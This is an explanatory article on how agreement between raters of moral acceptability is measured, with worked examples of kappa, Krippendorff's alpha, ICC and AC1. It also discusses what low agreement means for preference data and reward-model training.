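# Agreement between raters on moral acceptability: how it is measured, how the interface changes it, and what low agreement means for training data

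## What a moral acceptability rating is and why raters are compared

A moral acceptability rating is a person's judgment, on a stated scale, of how morally acceptable an action or response is. AI developers collect these ratings to test whether a model judges actions roughly as people do, and to train models by rewarding the responses that people found more acceptable. Several people usually rate each item (a scenario, a sentence or an AI response), and they often give different ratings. Researchers therefore report inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how far raters (also called annotators) give the same or similar ratings to the same items.

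Suppose three raters score the scenario "A father reads his teenage daughter's text messages without telling her" on a scale from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (morally acceptable), and they give it 2, 4 and 3.

### From three answers to one label

Before those three numbers can be used to test or train a model, someone has to word the question, pick a response format (a yes or no, a point on a scale, a slider position, or a choice between two items), and decide how many raters to ask and how to combine their answers. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MM-SCALE* for a benchmark, or standard test, of AI models that read both images and text. Raters saw a picture with a written action and answered the question "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" from 1 to 5. Three people rated each of the 21,977 actions, except where quality control removed a submission, and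 the mean of their ratings became the correct answer. The interface also compared each rating with an AI model's prediction and asked the rater to reconfirm if the two differed by a point or more. Raters went through this step for 24% of the actions and changed their answer in about 7% of those cases.

Turning several ratings into one label is called aggregation, and the choice of method matters most when the ratings are spread out. The mean of 2, 4 and 3 is 3, as is the mean of 3, 3 and 3, or of 1, 3 and 5. A majority vote gives no result for the father, since no two raters chose the same point. If the researcher first collapses the scale into "unacceptable" and "acceptable", the 2 and the 4 fall on opposite sides and the 3 is dropped. A soft label keeps the proportions, here a third of the raters at each of 2, 3 and 4. But many project teams want a single value. In interviews for *Data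 Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), three of ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects described items that they believed were truly ambiguous but that still needed one label for the next stage of the work.

A spread like the father's is not unusual. The three ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 or 1, depending on the formula, and the average in *MM-SCALE* is 0.68. Such disagreement affects the test in which Park and colleagues compare two actions set in the same picture. They keep only pairs whose mean ratings differ by at least one point, and count a model as right if it orders the two as the raters did. The models were right 53% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a single human rater, scored against the other two, was right only 72% of the time. When the researchers removed actions whose ratings had a standard deviation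 above 1, the human figure rose to 80%. The best model still fell short of that, so disagreement among raters explains some of the misses on this test but not all.

### From labels to training data

Developers can also turn ratings into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. Suppose the same three raters score a second scenario, in which the father asks his daughter first and reads the messages with her, and answer 4, 4 and 5. The means are 3 and 4.33, so a developer can record the second scenario as "chosen" and the first as "rejected". The pair doesn't record that the middle rater gave both scenarios a 4, or how far apart the means were. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often reduce rankings to chosen and rejected because such data makes training easier.

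A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual assumption behind it, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

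When the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and when A's score is 1 higher, it wins about 73% of the time. The developer then trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and measures the change in each response's probability against a fixed reference copy of the model.

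Researchers have used moral judgments in several of these forms to train and test models. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) used people's numerical morality ratings as the reward. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, a model that answers moral questions, included 28,000 pairs of everyday actions compared for acceptability. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used existing labels to pair acceptable actions with unacceptable ones, treated the acceptable action as the chosen one, and tested whether reward models scored it higher.

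Small amounts of such data can have a large effect. In *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French dataset of short moral stories, the researchers used DPO to train a model on pairs of moral and immoral actions, sometimes marking the moral action as preferred and sometimes the immoral one. Training on 84 examples visibly shifted which action the model assigned the higher probability. After training on 840, the model almost always favoured the kind of action that had been marked as preferred. The result comes from one fairly small model, but it suggests that the choice of preferred action in each pair can matter a good deal, including for pairs on which raters were divided.

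### Reliability, validity and moral correctness

Researchers compare raters with one another mainly because they don't have a true label for every item. Harvey and colleagues point out that if they did, they would not need raters. Agreement is also easy to compute, and reviewers expect it. Seven of the ten researchers in the interviews had calculated it. Four said high agreement does not imply correct labels, but interviewees also felt they often needed high agreement for outsiders to accept their data.

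In measurement theory, as Jacobs and Wallach (2019) summarize it in *Measurement and Fairness*, reliability is whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity is whether it is right. Their simplest example is a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus some error, and if the errors fall evenly on both sides, the average of many readings approaches the true height. If everyone keeps their shoes on, the readings agree closely but are all too high, and taking more of them does not help. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity.

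Agreement between raters is evidence of one kind of reliability, which is whether a measurement stays the same when someone else takes it. Rater stability, the extent to which the same person gives the same answer on another occasion, is evidence of another kind. Neither establishes validity. Harvey and colleagues note that raters may agree because they all misread the concept in the same way or share a mistaken assumption. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, adds that oversimplified instructions and tight deadlines can also raise agreement for bad reasons.

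A further difficulty with moral ratings is that it is not obvious what the "true height" would be. It could be how acceptable some population finds the father's behaviour. A large, well-drawn survey could come close to measuring that, though three raters who happen to agree may not. Or it could be how acceptable the behaviour really is. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) separate these as descriptive ethics, which records the moral views people hold, and normative ethics, which asks what is right and why. They surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found a number that claimed to do descriptive ethics while their models produced verdicts on new cases, which belongs to normative ethics.

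Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Three slaveholders in 1800 might all have given 5 to returning a runaway slave to his owner, and their ratings would have accurately recorded what slaveholders thought. If raters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. But people from the same society are not very independent, and there is no agreed standard for checking whether each rater is that reliable. A moral relativist, who ties right and wrong to a society's norms, can give agreement more weight, but would need the agreement of that society, not of three people on a labelling platform. Park and colleagues describe their labels as the combined judgments of English-speaking raters in the United States and Britain, and say that departing from them does not by itself make a model morally wrong.

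### Five sources of disagreement

Whether raters agree does not show whether their judgments are correct. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) summarizes earlier classifications of why raters differ. Together they list error, ambiguous text, an imprecise labelling scheme, changes in a rater's state of mind and personal opinion. Any of these could explain the answers 2, 4 and 3.

Carelessness is the simplest explanation for disagreement. The rater who answered 4 may have skimmed the sentence and missed the words "without telling her". The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed such errors on tiredness or on shortcuts such as judging by keywords. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, that some raters also choose their answers to earn more per hour.

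Even if all three raters read every word, the item leaves out the daughter's age, which could be 13 or 19, and whether the father has reason to fear for her safety. Each rater fills in these details differently and judges the resulting story. Such details can change a rating. Accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky in writing, but Park and colleagues' raters judged it neutral after seeing the picture, in which a concerned older adult offers water to a visibly overheated person in a public place in daylight.

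Raters can also hold the same view and pick different numbers because they read the scale differently. One rater may give a 5 to conduct that is merely fine, while another keeps it for conduct that deserves praise. A 3 may mean "neutral", "not sure" or "it depends". Published scales differ on these points. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used a slider from −10 to +10 and reserved the top for the most virtuous actions possible. Brushing one's teeth would presumably land near 0 on that slider and at 5 on the *MM-SCALE* question. *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), a study of online comments about celebrities in disgrace, used a scale that ran the other way, from 1 for totally acceptable to 4 for totally unacceptable, with no midpoint.

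A rater may also answer the same question differently at different times. Someone whose view of the father is between "rather bad" and "hard to say" might answer 2 today and 3 next week, despite paying full attention both times. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language-labelling tasks.

Raters may also differ over right and wrong. One may think a teenager's privacy outweighs a parent's worry, while another puts the parent's duty of care first. To look for such differences, Lo and colleagues gave their 57 raters a questionnaire about moral values and sorted them into two groups by their answers. On average, both groups rated the comments 2.03 on the four-point acceptability scale. They differed slightly over particular celebrities, with averages of 2.05 and 2.27 for comments about Ellen DeGeneres,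 for instance. But after a correction for chance, the same people, reading the same comments, agreed less than half as well on acceptability as on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity. Carelessness alone would not easily explain that difference, although part of it may come from the two questions using different scales.

A single agreement figure mixes all five sources, because it depends only on the raters' answers and not on how they reached them. Misjudging the source can do harm. Harvey and colleagues report research on managers of labelling projects who treated every low-agreement label as an error. These managers rejected large numbers of raters and refused to pay them, when the more likely cause was unclear instructions or items that nobody could have labelled.

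Different kinds of study can partly separate the sources of disagreement. Asking the same people again exposes random disagreement, which *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes to passing states such as inattention or fatigue. Surveys that compare groups of raters can reveal differences in values, and experiments that change the wording, the scale or the amount of detail show how much ratings depend on how researchers ask the question. None of these methods fully isolates one source. For example, careless raters and wavering ones both look inconsistent when asked again. Repeated ratings also can't distinguish a rater who never uses the top of the scale from one with strict principles, since both look consistent.

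### A rater's own view or a written rule

The meaning of low agreement also depends on what researchers asked the raters to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask raters for their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs this kind of data. In prescriptive annotation, researchers give raters a written rule to apply regardless of their own views, which is what a social media company needs if it wants a model to enforce its content policy.

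In the father's case, a descriptive question would be "How acceptable do you personally find this?" The differences between answers of 2, 4 and 3 might then be what the researcher wanted to learn about. Röttger and colleagues argue that agreement statistics on such data can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the raters worked. Some of the spread may still be error, but without a rule the researcher has no standard for telling an error from an opinion.

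A prescriptive version might state that reading another person's private messages without consent is unacceptable unless someone's life is in danger. If raters gave the same three answers under this rule, either some of them misapplied it or the rule has a gap, perhaps because it does not say whether a parent can consent on a child's behalf. The researcher can retrain the raters or rewrite the rule, and should expect agreement to rise. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed written guidelines raised agreement sharply.

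Such high agreement shows that raters followed the rule, but not whether the rule is good. The people who wrote the instructions made the moral decision instead of the raters. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that these writers often work for wealthy technology companies, while the raters, many of them in poorer countries, seldom have a way to question the rules they are told to apply. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in written rules, because outsiders can read and dispute them.

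Many datasets do not clearly choose between collecting raters' own views and having them apply a rule. *MM-SCALE* does not ask for the rater's personal view or supply a rule. It treats the ratings as a description of what its raters think, but averages them into one answer. Röttger and colleagues warn that aggregating descriptive labels discards the variety that made them worth collecting, and that a dataset built with neither approach in mind has no clear use. A developer who receives the ratings 2, 4 and 3 without knowing what the raters were asked to do cannot tell whether to fix the rule, retrain a rater or keep the differences.

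## How agreement is calculated, and why the same ratings give different figures

Researchers who publish a rated dataset usually report agreement between the raters as a single figure. Different formulas for calculating it can give results from about 0 to almost 0.9 on the same ratings. To illustrate why, this section uses a small invented dataset in which three raters score five scenarios from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (morally acceptable). The second scenario is the one about the father from the previous section.

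| Scenario | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper puts new date labels on expired baby food | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A father reads his teenage daughter's messages without telling her | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A passer-by returns a lost wallet with the cash still in it | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A nurse tells a dying man, falsely, that his estranged son has called | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| A driver knocks down a cyclist and drives off | 1 | 2 | 1 |

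All three raters put the shopkeeper and the driver near the bottom of the scale and the passer-by near the top. But they seldom pick the same number, and their ratings of the nurse are far apart.

### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave an item the same rating, averaged over the items. If $n_{ik}$ of the $m$ raters gave rating $k$ to item $i$, and there are $N$ items, then

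$$A_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{k} n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

Three raters produce three pairs of ratings per scenario, so the table's five scenarios give 15 pairs. Three pairs match: the two 1s for the shopkeeper, the two 5s for the passer-by and the two 1s for the driver. Raw agreement is 3/15, or 0.20.

Some matches are luck, and the amount of luck depends on the scale. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, point out that two people who answer at random will agree half the time if they have two options and a third of the time if they have three. They will also agree more often if one answer is much more common than the rest. Raw percentages from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. Kappa measures correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$, and dividing by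 the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and estimates chance agreement from each rater's mix of answers. If rater 1 uses point $k$ for a share $p_{1k}$ of the items and rater 2 for a share $p_{2k}$, then $A_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$. In the table, raters 1 and 3 match on two scenarios out of five, so $A_o$ is 0.40. Rater 1 gave two 1s, a 2, a 4 and a 5, while rater 3 gave a 1, a 2, a 3 and two 5s. Chance agreement is (2×1 + 1×1 + 1×2)/25 = 0.20, and kappa is (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.25. Raters 2 and 3 never match, and their kappa is −0.14.

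Fleiss's kappa can be used with more than two raters. It pools all their ratings and sets chance agreement to $A_e = \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of all ratings in category $k$. The 15 ratings contain four 1s, four 2s, one 3, three 4s and three 5s, so chance agreement is (16 + 16 + 1 + 9 + 9)/225 = 0.227. Kappa is (0.20 − 0.227)/(1 − 0.227) = −0.03, which means the three raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

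Artstein and Poesio explain that Fleiss's kappa generalizes Scott's pi, an older measure that also pools the raters' answers, and not Cohen's kappa. Pooling changes the result when one rater is stricter than another. Suppose two raters judge 100 actions, and one calls 70 acceptable while the other calls only 30 acceptable. They agree on 60 actions, 30 that both accept and 30 that both reject. Cohen's formula puts chance agreement at 0.42 and kappa at 0.31. When the answers are pooled, half of them are "acceptable", so chance agreement is 0.50 and the result is 0.20. Cohen's formula gives the higher figure because it in effect discounts part of the disagreement that comes from a steady difference in strictness.

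Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled version for checking whether other raters would reproduce the labels, since a steady difference in strictness makes labels less reproducible too. They also see a use for Cohen's version, because when a lenient rater and a strict one agree about an item, their verdict deserves more trust than the same verdict from two like-minded raters. With many raters, the two versions give nearly the same result.

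### Krippendorff's alpha and the distance between ratings

Both kappas count a 1 against a 2 as no better than a 1 against a 5. On a moral scale this ignores most of what the ratings say. Krippendorff's alpha gives credit for near misses. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings drawn from anywhere in the dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure distance between points $c$ and $k$:

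- **Nominal** distance treats the points as unordered categories. It is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they differ.
- **Interval** distance is the squared difference, $(c-k)^2$, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.
- **Ordinal** distance uses only the order of the points. It is the square of the number of ratings lying between $c$ and $k$, plus half of those at $c$ and half of those at $k$: $\left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$, where $n_g$ is how often the raters used point $g$.

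With nominal distance, 12 of the 15 pairs within scenarios differ, so $D_o$ is 0.80. The 15 ratings form 105 pairs, of which 18 match (six pairs of 1s, six of 2s, three of 4s and three of 5s) and 87 differ, so $D_e$ is 87/105, or 0.829. Alpha is 1 − 0.80/0.829 = 0.03. This is slightly higher than Fleiss's kappa, which was −0.03, because alpha's chance term never pairs a rating with itself, a correction that becomes negligible in large datasets.

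With interval distance, the squared differences within the five scenarios add up to 2, 6, 2, 14 and 2, for a total of 26 across 15 pairs, so $D_o$ is 1.73. Across all 105 pairs, the squared differences add up to 516, so $D_e$ is 4.91. Alpha is 1 − 1.73/4.91 = 0.65. With ordinal distance, the averages are 13.2 within scenarios and 38.0 overall, and alpha is again 0.65.

If a developer wants a yes or no label and merges ratings of 3 and above into "acceptable", the raters become unanimous about the shopkeeper, the passer-by and the driver, and split two to one on the father and the nurse. Four of the 15 pairs differ, so $D_o$ is 0.267. The seven "acceptable" and eight "unacceptable" ratings make 56 mixed pairs out of 105, so $D_e$ is 0.533 and alpha is 0.50. Merging removes the small differences between 1 and 2, but it also makes a 2 against a 3 count as much as a 1 against a 5. Alpha also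 depends on where the ratings are divided. It is 0.48 if only 4 and 5 count as acceptable, and 0.36 with a cut at 2 and above.

All of these results are correct. For a developer who trains on yes or no labels, the relevant figure is 0.50, because it measures agreement on the labels in use. A developer who keeps the five-point ratings has more reason to quote 0.65. The 0.03 would matter only to someone who needed raters to choose exactly the same point on the scale.

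A single figure also doesn't show where raters disagree. The nurse scenario, one of five, accounts for 14 of the 26 points of squared difference. In a separate chapter on agreement, Artstein warns that overall coefficients can hide differences between raters and in the difficulty of items, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

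### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from variance. Ratings vary partly because the scenarios differ and partly because people rate the same scenario differently. If $\sigma^2_b$ is the variance between items and $\sigma^2_w$ the variance among ratings of the same item, the ICC for one rater is

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_w}$$

To estimate it, the researcher computes two quantities. $MS_w$ is the average variance within an item, and $MS_b$ is the variance of the item means multiplied by the number of raters per item, $k$. The estimates for one rater and for the mean of $k$ raters are

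$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{MS_b - MS_w}{MS_b + (k-1)MS_w} \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{MS_b - MS_w}{MS_b}$$

In the table, the variances within the scenarios are 0.33, 1, 0.33, 2.33 and 0.33, which average 0.87. The scenario means are 1.33, 3, 4.67, 3.67 and 1.33. Their variance is 2.14, and three times that is 6.43. The ICC is therefore 5.57/8.17 = 0.68 for one rater and 5.57/6.43 = 0.87 for the mean of all three.

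The single-rater ICC is close to the interval alpha because, as Artstein and Poesio show, alpha with squared differences equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the variance of all the ratings. Here that is 1 − 0.87/2.46.

The ICC has several versions (James lists six in *Counting on Consensus*), and papers do not always specify which one they used. The formulas above are for datasets in which each item has its own random set of raters. Other versions, for raters who all judge every item, separate out each rater's overall leniency. Some of these measure absolute agreement, and others measure only consistency, which is whether raters put the items in the same order with the same spacing. If one rater gives four scenarios 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC is a perfect 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. Ordinary correlation also ignores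 the one-point difference. A developer who compares responses scored by different people needs absolute agreement, because a lenient rater's 4 may be compared with a strict rater's 3.

The same 15 ratings have now produced all of the following:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.20 |
| Fleiss's kappa | −0.03 |
| Alpha, unordered points | 0.03 |
| Alpha, 3 and above merged | 0.50 |
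| Alpha, ordinal or interval distance | 0.65 |
| ICC, one rater | 0.68 |
| ICC, mean of three raters | 0.87 |

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, found similar spreads when they applied 20 coefficients from a standard software package to four example datasets. In one, an artificial dataset of four raters judging the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, Fleiss's kappa was 0.04, interval alpha was 0.10 and Finn's coefficient was 0.92. Finn's coefficient compares the raters' differences with those expected if answers were spread evenly over the whole scale. These raters used only the middle of the scale, so their differences were small by comparison.

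### A measure for a five-point scale with missing ratings

Rating projects rarely get a rating from every rater for every item, because raters drop out, quality checks remove some submissions, and large projects give each person only a share of the items. According to James, Cohen's kappa works only for two raters, Fleiss's requires the same number of ratings for every item, and weighted kappa gives credit for near misses but is also limited to two raters. Ten Hove and colleagues found that most coefficients in the package they tested discard every item with a missing rating, which leaves no data if no item was rated by everyone.

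Krippendorff's alpha suits a 1 to 5 moral scale better, because it takes any number of raters, respects the order of the points and uses whatever pairs exist. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard measure on these grounds. If item $u$ has $m_u$ ratings $x_{ui}$, and $n$ is the total number of ratings on items that have at least two, then

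$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j} \delta^2(x_{ui}, x_{uj})$$

where $\delta^2$ is the chosen distance. Dividing by $m_u - 1$ gives every rating equal weight, however many others its item has. An item with a single rating drops out, since there is nothing to compare it with. If rater 3 had skipped the father, the interval alpha for the five scenarios would be 0.62 instead of 0.65.

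Krippendorff's worked example has four observers and 12 items, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 with nominal distance, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval. The choice between ordinal and interval depends on whether the researcher believes the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. On a moral scale nobody really knows whether the steps are equal, so ordinal distance is the more cautious choice. But a project that averages its ratings already treats them as equal, so interval distance is consistent with how it uses the data.

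If people who find a scenario upsetting tend to skip it, the remaining raters may agree more than the full group would have, and no formula can correct for ratings that are missing for reasons like this.

### When nearly every answer is the same

Most things people do are morally acceptable, and so are most responses from a well-trained model, so a dataset that samples either will contain mostly acceptable items. On such a dataset, kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two raters judge 100 responses. Both rate 90 of them "acceptable", and each objects to five of the other 10 that the other rater accepts. Raw agreement is 90%. But each rater says "acceptable" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05.

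Artstein and Poesio, who discuss nearly the same example, consider the low figure justified, though many researchers call this result a paradox. Reliable raters can tell the categories apart, and when one category dominates, their use of the rare one shows whether they can. Artstein and Poesio show that when disagreements are few and the rare category is small, kappa is roughly the proportion of one rater's rare labels that the other rater shares. Here that proportion is zero, because the raters never object to the same response.

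Gwet's AC1 is a proposed remedy. It keeps the kappa formula but changes the chance term. With $q$ categories,

$$A_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

AC1 is based on the idea that raters guess only on hard items, and that a lopsided mix of answers suggests they seldom had to guess. For the 100 responses, chance agreement falls from 0.905 to 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/0.905 = 0.89. The table below compares the two measures in three cases, each with 90% raw agreement and the 10 disagreements split evenly.

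| Both say acceptable | Both say unacceptable | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 85 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

AC1 avoids the collapse, but it does so by giving no credit, unlike kappa, for agreement on which responses are unacceptable. It even falls slightly when the raters start to agree on some of them. A more serious objection is that AC1 can be high when agreement is due entirely to chance, which it is meant to correct for. Two raters who read nothing, and each say "acceptable" at random 95% of the time, can expect raw agreement of 90.5% and an AC1 of about 0.90.

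The same problem arose in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), where 46 annotators graded how well documents answered search queries. One yes-or-no question was whether a document fully resolved the query by itself, and only 11.8% of the answers were "yes". Kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85. Together these figures imply raw agreement of about 88%. They also imply that when one annotator said "yes", a second agreed only about 48% of the time, and that when one said "no", a second agreed about 93% of the time. These two percentages are easier to interpret than either coefficient.

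In moral data, the rare category often matters most. A developer who wants to catch the few unacceptable responses should worry about a low kappa even if raw agreement is high. Raw agreement is enough if the developer only needs to know how often a second rater would repeat a label.

In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) found an alpha of only 0.23 when people ranked AI responses by how manipulative they were. They attributed this partly to lopsided answers, since 77% of the ratings judged the response designed to be manipulative as more manipulative than the plain one. They also thought people disagreed because subtle manipulation is ambiguous. Alpha can't show how much each explanation contributes. Their main conclusion, that the designed responses were more manipulative overall, does not require high agreement on each item.

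### One rater or the mean of several

Alpha and the kappas describe how well one rater's answer matches another's. But many datasets use the mean of several ratings as the label, and a mean is steadier than a single answer because individual quirks partly cancel out. Averaging over $k$ raters leaves the variance between items alone and divides the variance within them by $k$. Substituting $\sigma^2_w/k$ into the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $R_k$ that of the mean:

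$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

If one rater's reliability is 0.35, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of three raters a reliability of (3 × 0.35)/(1 + 2 × 0.35), or about 0.62, and the mean of ten about 0.84. Reaching 0.80 takes eight raters. For the same grades on a scale from 0 to 4, Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel means. Starting from 0.571, the formula gives 0.80 for a panel of three.

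James cites research proposing that datasets report the reliability of the aggregated label, since single-rater figures often understate how stable that label is. This is fair as long as the label is the mean of several ratings. The aggregate figure does not apply to a large dataset where most items have only one rater, even if several people labelled a small part of it as a check.

A mean rating can also be reliable when nobody holds the average view. Suppose two equally large camps rate 100 scenarios. Both camps give 30 of them a 1 and another 30 a 5. On the remaining 40, which might concern abortion or assisted dying, one camp answers 1 and the other answers 5. The true means are therefore 1, 5 and 3, and their variance across scenarios is 2.4. The variance within scenarios is 0 for the first 60 and 4 for the rest, or 1.6 on average. A single randomly chosen rater's reliability is therefore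 2.4/4.0 = 0.60, and the reliability of the mean of ten raters is 0.94.

Although 0.94 is excellent by any usual standard, 40 of the 100 labels will sit near 3, a rating that nobody in the population gave. The mean is reproducible because each new panel contains roughly the same mix of the two camps, and the label depends on that mix. If 70% of the raters came from the camp that answers 1, the contested scenarios would average 2.2 and would look rather unacceptable. Adding raters makes the mean more precise but no more representative of anyone's opinion. The spread of ratings for each item would reveal the problem, and James recommends publishing measures of spread alongside the agreement coefficient.

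### The choice of items

Chance-corrected measures compare disagreement within items with the variety of ratings across the whole dataset. That variety depends on which items the researcher chooses, so the result can change even when no rater changes an answer. Without the shopkeeper and the driver, the interval alpha for the other three scenarios would be 0.15. If the researcher had instead kept all five and added an unprovoked murder that everyone rated 1 and a rescue that everyone rated 5, alpha for the seven would be 0.79.

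A benchmark built from contested dilemmas will therefore tend to have a lower alpha than one that mixes atrocities with good deeds, even if the same people rate both and are equally consistent. So it is risky to compare alphas across datasets, or to conclude from a rise in alpha that better instructions helped, unless the items stayed the same. The average squared difference within items does not depend directly on the range of items. It is 1.73 for the original five scenarios, 2.44 for the three and 1.24 for the seven, and it changes only because people disagree more about some scenarios than others.

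### Confidence intervals

With few items, the figures are also very uncertain. When one of the five scenarios is left out, interval alpha ranges from 0.47 (without the passer-by) to 0.80 (without the nurse). Artstein and Poesio note that alpha has no known sampling distribution, so researchers estimate its confidence interval by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, to make a new dataset of the same size, and compute its alpha. They repeat both steps a thousand times or more and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

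Testing whether agreement is better than chance is much less useful. Artstein and Poesio stress that nobody doubts raters agree more often than they would by chance, and that researchers need to know how far raters fall short of perfect agreement.

The number of items needed depends on how rare the rarest category is. Artstein and Poesio cite a rule of thumb from Krippendorff that the sample should be large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two raters each call 5% of responses unacceptable, they will agree on that label by chance about once in 400 responses, so the sample needs 2,000. Fewer items are needed when the categories are more even. ATLAS.ti's software manual *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives a minimum of 139 for two raters, four equally common categories and a required alpha of 0.80.

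Bootstrapping items shows how much the result depends on which items the researcher picked, but not on which people did the rating. Schmidt and colleagues checked both. Their alpha of 0.571 had a 95% interval of 0.535 to 0.604, based on 7,080 grades, and when they left out any one of the 46 annotators, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581. In a dataset with only three raters, leaving one out could change the result a lot, and a narrow interval from bootstrapped items would not show this. If items come in groups, such as ten versions of the same dilemma, the researcher should resample whole groups, as Schmidt and colleagues did with documents that belonged to the same query. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

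### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Papers often describe their agreement as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. Even in that example, the label depended on the formula. For the patients from New Orleans, kappa was 0.30 ("fair") when only exact matches counted as agreement and 0.79 ("substantial") when neighbouring classes also counted.

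The other common cut-offs come from content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories and draw conclusions from the counts. Artstein and Poesio trace them to a 1980 book in which Krippendorff treated an alpha above 0.80 as good and one between 0.67 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta brought them into computational linguistics in an influential 1996 article. Krippendorff had described the lower limit as "highly tentative and cautious", and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

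The main argument for such scales is that researchers have used them for a long time. A handbook from AgreeStat says that researchers with years of experience using kappa have found Landis and Koch's benchmarks useful. The benchmarks may be useful within one field, where people use the same measure on similar material, but that experience is much weaker support for applying them to moral ratings, where projects differ in their rating scales, formulas and items. Agreement on the five scenarios would count as "slight", "moderate" or "substantial" depending on how the researcher treated the points on the rating scale, and every version of alpha would fall below 0.667.

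The cut-offs make most sense when each item has a correct label that raters sometimes miss. Suppose half the items are unacceptable, and two raters each identify the correct label 95% of the time, with independent errors. Their kappa will be about 0.81, so a cut-off of 0.80 requires about 95% accuracy. If only a tenth of the items are unacceptable, the same two raters will have a kappa of about 0.61, well below the cut-off. The accuracy needed to meet a fixed cut-off therefore depends on the share of unacceptable items in the dataset, even when every item has a correct label.

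This reasoning roughly holds when raters apply a written rule, but not when they give their own moral views. In the second case, an alpha of 0.40 might accurately reflect disagreement in the population, and a project that kept revising its instructions until alpha reached 0.80 could end up with data that no longer record what people think.

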